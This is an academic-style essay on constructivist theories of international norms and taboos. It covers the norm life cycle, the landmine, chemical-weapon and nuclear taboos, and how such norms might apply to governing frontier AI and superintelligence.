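# Norms, identities and taboos in the international governance of AI

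## What constructivists mean by norms, identities and taboos

Constructivism is an approach to international relations which holds that shared ideas about proper conduct, and states' ideas of who they are, shape what governments want as well as what they do. Since the late 1980s, scholars have used it to study subjects such as the end of slavery, the end of apartheid and the prohibitions on certain weapons. Artificial intelligence is a newer subject. Governments have begun to argue over common rules for AI, and some scientists and campaigners want a ban on building systems far more capable than people. Whether such rules take hold depends partly on material things like chips and money and, constructivists add, on what governments come to see as normal, shameful or out of the question.

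Constructivists start by asking why a government might not even consider an option that would serve its interests. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States fought Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that a small nuclear weapon could have been effective on a desert battlefield. American officials still in effect ruled out using one.

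### Power, interests and ideas

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sorts explanations of international rules into three groups, based on whether they give priority to power, interests or ideas.

Realists explain international rules by who holds power. In their view, powerful states write rules that suit them and distrust any deal from which a rival might gain more than they do. Realists doubt that a norm against using nuclear weapons has any effect of its own, and think that what looks like moral restraint is mostly prudence. On AI, they focus on the rivalry between the United States and China, and on the European Union's attempt to use its market power to make its AI law a world standard.

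Interest-based explanations start from what states could gain by cooperating. In these explanations, treaties and organisations are tools for overcoming poor information and broken promises. For AI, the important fact would be that a few rich producers and a great many users want different things from regulation. This approach can also account for norms. If nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, states have good reason to want a convention against using them.

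Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, sees some truth in both accounts but thinks they leave too much out. For years the American government resisted any taboo on nuclear use, while protest movements and states without the bomb pushed for one. This fits poorly with the idea that the strong make norms to serve themselves. It fits the interest-based account better, since the weak had an obvious interest in the taboo, but one would still have to explain how they got their way.

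The deeper constructivist objection is that both rivals take a state's interests as given. Katzenstein (1996), in *Alternative Perspectives on National Security*, argues that people construct interests in their dealings with one another, rather than discovering existing ones as rational actors. The United States feared Soviet missiles more than British ones because Britain was a friend, and the number of warheads does not explain the difference. An identity is an actor's understanding of who it is and what role it plays, and some of its interests follow from that understanding.

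A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors with a given identity. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that slavery rested on norms too, since slaveholders and many others thought it proper. People who want to change a norm usually begin by changing the frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that says what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. For example, describing AI as a race suggests that slowing down would be a mistake.

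### One decision about AI, two ways to reason

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and experts have not agreed on an exact definition. An AI system is uncontrollable if people cannot reliably direct it, correct it or shut it down. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, pairs the word with "uncontainable" to describe AI that could cause damage people are unable to limit.

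Superintelligence and uncontrollability are separate properties, since a superintelligence might in principle stay under control and a lesser system might not. A government building an uncontrollable system would also probably say that it was building a powerful one safely. So a norm against uncontrollable AI needs somebody to judge which systems it covers, a problem that hardly arises for a norm against dropping atomic bombs.

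In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) distinguish two logics that people might use to decide, for example, whether a government that leads in AI should allow an attempt to build superintelligence. Under the logic of consequences, people list the options, estimate what each would lead to, and choose the one that best serves what they already want.

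In the same spirit, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse almost exactly this decision. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state can win safely, lose safely, or be ruined along with the other in a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and C, which may be far larger than 1, is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The decision also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure anybody can be that superintelligence is possible.

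A simplified version of the model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a state is certain to win if it races and gets nothing if it does not. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, which is positive when C is below about 5.7 and negative above that. The full model adds a rival, so a state may also race out of fear. When the two states are nearly level and C is too low, both race, even if both expect it to end badly. At a higher C, both would rather pause, provided each trusts the other to do the same. At a still higher C, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to win.

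Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, though they think the room for one is limited at present. Their calculation includes no judgment that building a superintelligence is *wrong*, so under it a state should go ahead if C is low enough.

Under the logic of appropriateness, people match a situation to a role and do what the role requires. Olsen and March write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. An official reasoning this way might ask what sort of government gambles with everybody's lives and decide that hers is not that sort, without ever considering the value of C. But this logic does not always favour restraint. An official who thinks of her country as the one that gets there first could find a pause humiliating whatever the odds.

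Real statements mix interests and identity. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Keeping the American lead, which Trump also mentioned, is an interest. The word "globalist" concerns identity because it describes the kind of authority that a sovereign nation does not submit to.

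Calls for restraint are just as mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Security Council meeting that week that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which some 68,000 people had signed by late 2025 according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Both are rules about what one must not do, but the conditions for lifting them depend largely on judgements about consequences.

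March and Olsen expect such mixtures and describe several ways the logics might combine. People may follow whichever logic is clearer, calculating when they can foresee results and falling back on their role when they cannot. This gives no firm prediction for superintelligence, because the results are very hard to foresee and governments do not yet have a settled understanding of what a responsible AI power does. Or people may start by calculating and come to follow rules as they gain experience. In that case, calculation should dominate early decisions about superintelligence, since nobody has any experience of it.

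The two sides also overlap in the game-theoretic model. Roussel and colleagues concede that governments act on the cost they *perceive*, which may not be the true cost. The payoffs cannot explain how that perception forms or why it might differ between Washington and Beijing, and constructivists would start with those questions.

### Norms that limit and norms that define

A regulative norm limits behaviour that people might engage in with or without the rule. The norm against using nuclear weapons first is an example. A constitutive norm defines who counts as what. Katzenstein mentions the large battleships of the early twentieth century, which gave the states that owned them the standing of a world power as well as guns.

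Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, shows that the same norm can have both effects. The nuclear taboo limits what a state may do with its arsenal. It also helps separate "weapons of mass destruction" from the "conventional" weapons that states regard as usable, and it has become part of what it means to be a "civilized" state. During the Gulf War people said that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons, a remark as much about who counts as civilized as about tactics. Tannenwald also identifies an effect she calls permissive. By drawing moral attention to nuclear weapons, the taboo may shield other kinds of destruction from criticism.

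For AI, the comparable word would be "responsible". If governments agreed that a responsible state does not let anyone build AI that people cannot control, a state that allowed it would lose standing, in addition to any other consequences. But constitutive norms could just as well encourage states to build advanced AI. Frontier AI may be becoming this century's battleship, something a country must have to be taken seriously. At the same UN session, President Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models. His stated reason was partly practical, that regions should be able to audit such systems without depending on a few companies, so the speech also fits an interest-based reading. Norms could also have a permissive effect, since a strict rule about superintelligence might make everything short of it look acceptable.

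### Taboos, and why non-use does not prove one

A taboo is an especially strong prohibition, tied to danger, under which people hardly consider the forbidden act at all. Tannenwald insists that the nuclear taboo is the belief about non-use, not non-use itself. It has several of the outward marks of a taboo. People expect something awful to follow a violation, and there is a clear line that even one small bomb would cross, putting everybody in a new world. It lacks other marks, since the nuclear powers have never accepted a general legal ban on use. They also keep the weapons ready, whereas Hindus who observe the taboo on beef, her point of comparison, do not keep beef for emergencies.

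In her account, it is still a taboo because people treat it as one. This is circular to some extent. Political and military leaders used the word in the early 1950s, when hardly any tradition of non-use existed. She answers that such beliefs affect people's choices, whether or not the facts yet match them.

Because the taboo is a matter of belief, decades without a nuclear attack do not show that it exists. Fear of retaliation would produce the same record. That fear cannot explain why the United States also held back against enemies who could not retaliate, but Price and Tannenwald list many other reasons for restraint: too few bombs, doubts about their military value, disagreement over policy, the opinions of allies and chance. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that the usual split between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations is too coarse, because scholars tend to conflate cost and credibility,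 which are separate reasons for restraint. It also criticizes research on norms for neglecting how people dispute them.

These distinctions matter because different reasons for restraint stop applying under different conditions. A general who holds back for lack of bombs will stop holding back when factories deliver more. One who objects to destroying cities might accept a small, precise weapon, but one who thinks any nuclear use is wrong would not.

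The error is easier to see with superintelligence. Nobody has built one because nobody has been able to, so its absence is not evidence of a taboo. Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. People would not publish such plans if a taboo made building superintelligence unthinkable.

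### Evidence for something nobody can see

Nobody can observe a norm directly. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the same is true of interests and threats, which scholars also infer from what people say and do. But norms leave evidence, because people who break one tend to explain themselves. When the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, its officials gave reasons why they had to, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against mines.

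Tannenwald looks for a taboo in discourse (how people talk about the weapon), institutions (what treaties restrict it) and conduct (whether armies plan to do without it). In records of private decisions, she looks for what she calls taboo talk. If only material reasons counted, officials would discuss targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a taboo were at work, some would also say that "we just don't do things like this", or at least complain that other people think so. The flat refusal shows that the speaker has accepted the taboo, while the complaint shows only that someone counts it as a drawback of using the weapon. She also asks whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to use the weapon or on those who object.

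Realists reply that what officials say is weak evidence of why they act. The best answer is that some officials who spoke of a taboo wanted to be rid of it, and they had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans. Still, this shows only that they believed *others* would object, which a realist can treat as an ordinary political constraint. Tannenwald also argues that material reasons for not using a weapon may themselves depend on the norm. For example, an army may be unprepared to use a weapon because people already regarded it as illegitimate. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any practical obstacle might turn out to result from a norm.

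Silence is the hardest thing to interpret, because people stop discussing a norm once they take it for granted, the last stage of the life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. They give the example of the journal *International Organization*, which published only one article on gender or women in its first fifty years. They doubt that the editors knowingly rejected such articles, and suggest that it did not occur to scholars to write them. An outsider reading the back issues could not have distinguished this from a lack of interest.

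So researchers combine several kinds of evidence. Historical archives show what officials said in private, but governments usually open them decades late, so few records of decisions about frontier AI are available yet. Diplomatic statements and votes are available immediately but may be insincere. Survey experiments can vary one reason at a time to test whether people still refuse, though the respondents are seldom the people who decide. Studies of texts and campaigns can trace where a frame came from and who promoted it. Comparisons between countries help to separate the effects of identity from those of power, if researchers can find states of similar strength that behave differently. Older technologies provide precedents, but AI may not be similar enough for them to apply.

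## Theory: how international norms emerge, spread and fail

Most accounts of how norms come to exist start from the norm life cycle, a model that Finnemore and Sikkink published in 1998. A norm first emerges, then cascades through states, and finally states internalize it, taking it for granted and no longer debating it. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons. Norms don't always complete the cycle, and many never leave the first stage.

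Finnemore and Sikkink drew their examples mainly from women's rights, especially the vote, and the laws of war. No government had an obvious interest in promoting votes for women. One would expect governments to be least willing to let norms restrict them in wartime.

### Emergence

New norms start with norm entrepreneurs, the people, groups or states that work to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a banker from Geneva, became one after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Army commanders then regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could spare medics and the wounded and still win.

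Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain the motives of norm entrepreneurs without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. But entrepreneurs also calculate carefully how to change what other people want, so both of March and Olsen's logics apply from the start. Much of this calculation is about how to frame an issue. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They did much better once they had renamed it and presented it as violence against women. Some entrepreneurs also misbehave on purpose. The suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes because they wanted to change the accepted idea of what was proper for women.

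Norm entrepreneurs need an organizational platform. Some build their own, such as the Red Cross or the campaign against landmines. Others work inside an existing organization such as the United Nations or the World Bank, which has resources and leverage over weak states but also its own agenda. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. Campaigners who face a powerful state usually have no leverage and can only try to persuade it.

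Most norms must also become part of international rules before they can spread widely. Written rules make clear what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. Women's suffrage was an exception; it began to spread before any such rules existed.

A norm reaches its tipping point when enough states have adopted it for others to follow without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. They draw this pattern from past cases, and they admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

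It also matters which states have joined. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Few countries could host a serious attempt to build superintelligence, so a third of the world's governments might adopt a norm against building it without including any of those countries.

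### Cascade and internalization

After the tipping point, the norm spreads rapidly in a "norm cascade". States that already hold the norm praise those that adopt it and criticize those that do not, and sometimes add rewards or sanctions. International organisations and campaigners join in. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments give in to this pressure because they care about their identity. Once enough states follow a norm, following it becomes part of what it means to be a state, or at least a liberal or a European one.

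Finnemore and Sikkink name legitimacy, conformity and esteem as states' motives for adopting a norm. Legitimacy matters in practice because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so a government with a bad name abroad may find it harder to stay in power. Conformity is the wish to belong. Esteem means that leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalizing from individuals to states is difficult.

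People internalize norms through professional training and habit. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals, and both groups bring those values with them when they work in government. Once a norm becomes habit, people rarely debate it. Few now discuss whether women should vote or armies should spare medics.

### Which norms do well

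Finnemore and Sikkink also collect claims about what helps a norm succeed. Clear and specific norms should do better than vague ones. A norm should also do better if it makes a claim about all people everywhere, if admired states already hold it, and if it resembles a norm that people already accept. Wars and depressions create openings for new norms by discrediting older ideas. Governments that feel insecure about their standing should be the most eager to adopt new norms.

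The most specific claim about the content of norms is that norms of legal equality spread well between cultures, as do norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when few steps separate the cause from the victim. This might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. It might also explain why norms against smoking gained strength once people knew about second-hand smoke.

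The list is so long that almost any successful norm matches something on it, which makes it a weak guide to which norms will succeed in the future. For example, it is hard to predict from the list whether a norm against uncontrollable superintelligence would succeed, because the possible victims are clearly innocent but the causal chain from training a model to somebody's death is long and so far hypothetical.

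### The suffrage and landmine figures

Finnemore and Sikkink measure the spread of women's suffrage from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in the United States. By 1930, twenty countries had given women the vote, about a third of those that then existed. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, as the rate rose from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

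The speed alone proves little, because the number of independent states was growing and a world war fell in the middle of the second period. Krook and True (2012) mention in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms* that only slightly more than half of the 51 founding members of the United Nations in 1945 allowed women equal voting rights or let them hold public office. That suggests that much of the rush came after the war, when many countries were writing new constitutions. States can change at the same time because they went through the same upheaval, without imitating one another.

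The better evidence is that the reasons for adoption changed. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without it. Power does not explain the early adoptions very well either, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain.

The landmine case was far quicker. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and that 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December. The second figure is a mistake. The UN disarmament office's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention* reports that 122 states *signed* in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and that 133 had signed by the time the treaty came into force on 1 March 1999. Signing expresses support, but a state is bound only once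 it ratifies. Canada ratified first, followed by Ireland and Mauritius, according to the Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The treaty needed forty ratifications and had them about nine months after the conference.

So support did go from a third of states to about two thirds in seven months, but fewer governments had committed themselves than the original sentence implies. The date also partly reflects when the signing conference was held. Canada had called for a treaty only fourteen months earlier and then held a two-day conference to sign it, so signatures would bunch together on those days whatever each government's reasons were.

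### A cascade among ten states

A small example shows why the tipping point is so hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described models of this type in 1978.

Suppose each of ten states adopts a norm once a given number of others have adopted it. State A needs no others, because campaigners at home have already won. State B needs one, C needs two, and so on up to J, which needs all nine. A adopts the norm, which is enough for B, then A and B are enough for C, and so on until all ten have adopted it.

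Suppose C is slightly more cautious and waits for three others instead of two. A and B still join, but C and D are now both waiting for a third member, and no other state will join before they do. The norm stops at two states, even though nine of the ten are as willing as before.

| Case | Others that must have joined first (A to J) | States that join |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
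| C is more cautious | 0, 1, **3**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |
| C is more cautious, but campaigners win over J | 0, 1, **3**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, **0** | 10 |

Opinion was nearly identical in the first two cases, though somebody who saw only the final counts would probably conclude that it was far more hostile in the second. The third case shows a way out, which is to persuade any one of the states holding back to join without waiting, even J, which was the most reluctant.

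In this example the tipping point depends on how the ten requirements are distributed, so a third is not a general threshold. Real states also differ in how much influence they have. If C would accept one particular neighbour in place of any three states, that neighbour is critical for C even if it has no mines or, for an AI norm, no computer chips.

### Norms that change meaning as they spread

Krook and True think that the adopters of a norm have usually not all adopted the same thing, so counting them can mislead. They say that scholars like Finnemore and Sikkink describe the spread of norms as a dynamic process but treat each norm as fixed. They argue that norms are themselves processes, and that many spread *because* they are vague enough to mean different things to different governments. Norms change partly from within, as people argue over what a norm requires, and partly from outside,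 as neighbouring norms shift and supporters tie their cause to new ones.

Women's political rights changed in both ways. In the UN's early years, the phrase meant the right to vote and to stand for office. In 1952 the General Assembly adopted a convention on those rights by 46 votes to none, with eleven abstentions. However, more than forty of the states that joined it opted out of some of its provisions. By the 1970s women could vote and stand for office almost everywhere but still held few offices, so campaigners began to demand that more women hold them. They tied this demand to peace and human rights, and in 1995 the UN's conference in Beijing set a target of 30 percent women in decision-making positions.

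One reply is to treat the later demand as a new norm with its own life cycle. This preserves the model, but the analyst then has to decide where one norm ends and the next begins, and that decision affects whether a cascade appears.

Vagueness does not seem necessary, either. The Ottawa treaty forbids states to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and UNODA notes that it allows no reservations. Yet 122 states signed it in two days. Judging by the two cases, vagueness makes an agreement easier to sign, while a precise rule makes it harder for states to pretend afterwards that they are complying. Governments could quickly agree that AI should be "responsible" without agreeing on anything else.

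Local actors also change norms to fit their own beliefs, which scholars call localization. Norms may also arise or shift through what officials routinely do, with no entrepreneur involved. *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* includes a scenario of change through "accidental incompetence".

### Norms that decay

The life cycle has no stage for decline. Researchers in the 1990s mostly studied how norms appear and spread. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) describe a more sceptical mood since then, in which researchers have declared one norm after another to be eroding or dead. In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) argued that norms can disappear. Their examples include the norms against using mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they asked when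 a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only narrows it. Across six cases, they found that states challenge a norm by breaking it when the norm is not part of a system of international negotiation.

The ten-state example can also run in reverse. Suppose all ten have joined under the original numbers, and each leaves if too few others remain. C quits for reasons of its own. J needed nine others and now has eight, so it leaves. Then I has too few and leaves, and so on until eight states have left and only A and B remain.

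Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that most norms reported to have died did not. They re-examine the norms on mercenaries, submarines, torture and the duty to declare war, and find that these became obsolete, changed or were replaced. In their view, norms are resilient because each is part of a larger structure of norms. They also consider compliance a poor measure of a norm's strength, because norms can survive frequent violation and sometimes return decades later in modified form.

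Much of this dispute is about what "die" means. Percy and Sandholtz use it to mean ceasing to exist in any form, and by that standard hardly any norm could die. But a norm can survive in altered form and still fail the people it was supposed to protect. When American officials narrowed the definition of torture during the "war on terror", the norm against torture still existed but did little to protect the prisoners.

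The norm against landmines is now being tested. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Treaty, the last of them in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use and production, and at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. That total is a poor measure of the norm's strength, because it also includes casualties from explosives left over from earlier wars. Clearance continued in 2025, with 163 square kilometres of land cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

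All five countries border Russia. This fits a realist explanation, that governments kept the norm while doing so required little sacrifice and dropped it when the threat grew. A constructivist can point out that five departures fall far short of the chain reaction in the example, and that the arguments continue. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, while Canada, the UN and legal experts answer that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine's choice of word, like the American excuses over South Korea, suggests that the norm still has some force. Still, realism better explains the five states themselves, since the norm failed where keeping it had come to require the greatest sacrifice.

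### Opponents and great powers

Finnemore and Sikkink focus on the people who push for change and pay much less attention to those who resist it. In a 2016 article on resistance to new norms, the political scientist Alan Bloomfield calls defenders of the existing order "norm antipreneurs" and argues that they often have a built-in advantage. An entrepreneur has to get a text agreed, while an antipreneur can simply wait, and in a forum that decides by consensus, one refusal is enough to block the text. In the ten-state example, an antipreneur only has to make C slightly more nervous.

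The advantage comes from defending the status quo, so it can change hands. Sanders, writing in *International Affairs*, describes a well-organized coalition of conservative governments and groups that works to limit and roll back women's rights in UN agreements. In that case, feminists are defending the existing texts. Norm entrepreneurs can also change the forum. Landmine talks had been held in a body that worked by consensus, and Canada got around the objectors by inviting willing states to negotiate separately.

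Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that some norms take off because great powers oppose them. The usual view is that a norm succeeds either with great-power support or in spite of great-power opposition. Petrova studied the landmine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. The United States, Russia and China opposed both, and both spread quickly. She argues that such opposition leaves the position of leader vacant, and smaller states that want to be seen leading compete to fill it. Campaigners encourage them more by praising those that go first than by shaming those that lag behind.

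If she is right, cascades can start earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink expect, and for a different reason. A state that wants to lead would rather join second than eighth, the reverse of how the states in the example behave. But opposition from the great powers helps a norm spread only among other states. A landmine ban without the great powers still protects people, because each country that gives up mines reduces the number laid, whereas a superintelligence ban would protect nobody if it left out the countries able to build superintelligence, however many others signed.

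### The risk of circular reasoning

Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify their actions, because inferring the norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain would be circular.

Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point has a similar problem, which they do not fully solve. If a researcher finds it by looking for the year when adoptions speed up, then adoptions speed up afterwards by definition. The suffrage study avoids this because researchers can measure domestic pressure separately, and it changed too. For landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink offer a count in May and a count in December, which is much weaker evidence. They suggest using the date when a treaty comes into force as a substitute, but negotiators choose the number of ratifications required. The landmine treaty required forty, only about a fifth of all states.

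Researchers disagree on how to measure the strength of a norm. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists as measures the norm's legal standing, whether states comply with it and put it into practice, and concordance (roughly, how far states endorse it in what they say). Studies that use different measures have often reached opposite conclusions about the same norm.

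### Evidence for each stage

If a norm emerged as the model describes, a researcher should be able to name the norm entrepreneurs and their platform, and show that their arguments came before the policy change. Early adopters should have strong domestic campaigns. The model does not apply if states changed course before anyone campaigned, or after a powerful ally paid them to.

Identifying a tipping point requires deciding in advance what counts as adoption and which states are critical. A change in who adopts the norm and why, as happened with women's suffrage after 1930, suggests that the tipping point has been reached. For a norm on frontier AI, the evidence would be a government accepting limits that no domestic group has asked for and no trading partner has demanded.

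One would expect governments in a cascade to mention other adopters when they explain their own decisions, and holdouts to start making excuses. Adoption by states that give something up to join is much stronger evidence of a cascade than adoption by states with nothing to give up. The main rival explanation for a wave of adoptions is a common shock. If thirty governments restricted AI in the month after a disaster, they might all have been reacting to the disaster, and a researcher would need to show that the later ones were also reacting to the earlier ones.

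When states have internalized a norm, it shows in their training, budgets and plans. Officers do not learn how to use the weapon, or engineers do not propose the system, and nobody has to forbid it. The real test is whether states still follow the norm when they would gain from breaking it. Within thirty years of the Ottawa conference, the governments of five countries decided that they wanted the option of using landmines again, and left the Mine Ban Treaty.

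## Historical cases: how chemical and nuclear weapons became taboo

When constructivists argue that norms can restrain governments at war, they rely most on the prohibitions on chemical and nuclear weapons, which are older than the ban on landmines. The best-known account of the chemical weapons taboo is by the political scientist Richard Price, and that of the nuclear taboo is by Nina Tannenwald. Both think the taboo they studied was not inevitable and owed a good deal to luck.

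### Genealogy and process tracing

Price uses genealogy, a way of studying morals that Friedrich Nietzsche originated and Michel Foucault popularized. A genealogist starts from a time when people did not yet regard something as obviously wrong and traces the arguments, accidents and struggles that changed their opinion. Price and Tannenwald think the method suits chemical weapons because it allows for chance. It does not measure how much a norm contributed to any one decision. This makes its results hard to test, because a good storyteller can construct a history that leads to almost any outcome.

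Tannenwald uses process tracing, which means working out what the records should contain if each rival explanation were true, then following a decision step by step to see which explanation fits. One clue is whether officials talked about a taboo, and another is how their behavior changed over time. If American officials held back because they had too few atomic bombs, they should have become more willing to use them as the stockpile grew, whereas under a taboo extra bombs should have made little difference.

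Price and Tannenwald admit a weakness in their research: they studied two weapons that became taboo and none that did not. The machine gun would have been a good comparison, because the armies of the First World War would all have gained if they had all given it up, but none did.

### Gas: a ban that came before the weapon

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gases. According to Price (2013) in *The World's Red Line*, the delegates wanted such a grand conference to produce some agreements, and it was easy to give up a weapon that nobody had yet and few thought important.

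The declaration covered only shells, bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined the war. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches and argued that this was no crueller than blowing men to bits with artillery. Both sides went on to use gas on a huge scale.

Soldiers who had experienced gas disagreed about it. The characters in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks more. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, a gas casualty, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, agreed with him. Price thinks the 1899 declaration did more to create the taboo than soldiers' experience did. International law had already put gas in a separate class, so people argued over *any* use of it, even against troops, whereas they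 objected to other weapons for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians or the shipwrecked.

After the First World War, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and army gas departments that wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime spread alarming stories about future gas attacks, especially in the United States and Britain. The stories frightened people so much that they demanded a ban on gas weapons. By 1926, the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that public opposition to gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

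Diplomats returned to the subject of gas warfare at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts unanimously advised them to treat gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban on using it first. Hughes would have settled for less if the delegates had resisted, but they believed that they were only repeating earlier bans and could go on preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine rules and did not ratify it. Its clause on gas nevertheless became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of any gas as a weapon. The Geneva conference was about the arms trade, and the delegates did not think they had the authority to create a new norm, so they presented the ban as a restatement of an old one.

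Price's account is most convincing where it shows how each agreement drew authority from an earlier one. The Hague declaration required no sacrifice from states in 1899, but it let delegates in 1922 claim that they were promising nothing new. The 1922 treaty never took effect, yet it served the same purpose in 1925. Price and Tannenwald think the interwar agreements would probably have failed without the Hague declaration. This can't be tested, but the delegates' own reasoning supports it.

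Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, gives chance a smaller role. He argues that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on a much older taboo against poison, which military manuals treated as the weapon of criminals because it was treacherous and invisible. Price considers a special aversion to poison too easy an explanation. Both may be partly right. An old disgust for poison could explain why diplomats singled out gas in 1899, but not why so many veterans felt differently about gas.

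### Non-use in battle, 1939–45

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and some people expected gas warfare to be routine in the next world war. Germany later murdered people with gas in its camps, and Japan used chemical weapons in China, but the Western Allies and the Axis powers did not use gas against each other in battle.

Historians usually give three reasons for the restraint in using gas: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Price accepts that fear of retaliation largely explains Hitler's restraint. But Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than with incendiary bombs or submarine attacks on merchant ships, neither of which they gave up. They also ask why the armies were unready, and trace both the fear and the unreadiness to the stigma against gas. The political scientist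 Jeffrey Legro instead explains the restraint by the organizational cultures of the armed forces. Price and Tannenwald reply that officers often resist new weapons but rarely abstain from them altogether.

Deterrence is a much weaker explanation for the non-use of gas in the Pacific. Japanese troops were fighting from caves and tunnels, and even the most cautious assessment of American tests was that gas would work against them. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States faced no threat of retaliation. This is slightly overstated, because Japan was using chemical weapons in China, though it could hardly have threatened American cities with them. Price mentions that President Roosevelt had a personal antipathy to gas that his successor, Harry Truman, did not seem to share. If the island campaign had lasted another year or two, the United States might have used gas.

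After the Second World War, people remembered that Hitler had not used gas on the battlefield but forgot that he had held back mostly out of fear. When American senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, they reasoned that gas must be particularly bad if even Hitler had not used it. The public also never got used to gas as it did to bombing from the air, because few civilians had ever experienced a gas attack.

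### Civilization and the violations

The Hague signatories saw themselves as a society of civilized states that regulated its own wars. Price argues that this self-image made it harder for advanced countries to use gas on one another and easier to use it on people they considered uncivilized. Italy said that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas against Iran by telling his audience that *they* lived on a civilized continent.

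Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that every victim of gas since the First World War has been unable to retaliate in kind, so the ability to retaliate seems to have protected those who had it. But deterrence does not explain why most of those who lacked it were also spared. Price and Tannenwald list many wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind and did not, including those in Spain, Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. The idea of civilization does not fully explain this restraint either. If colonial wars fell outside the norm, France should have felt free to use gas in Algeria and Indochina.

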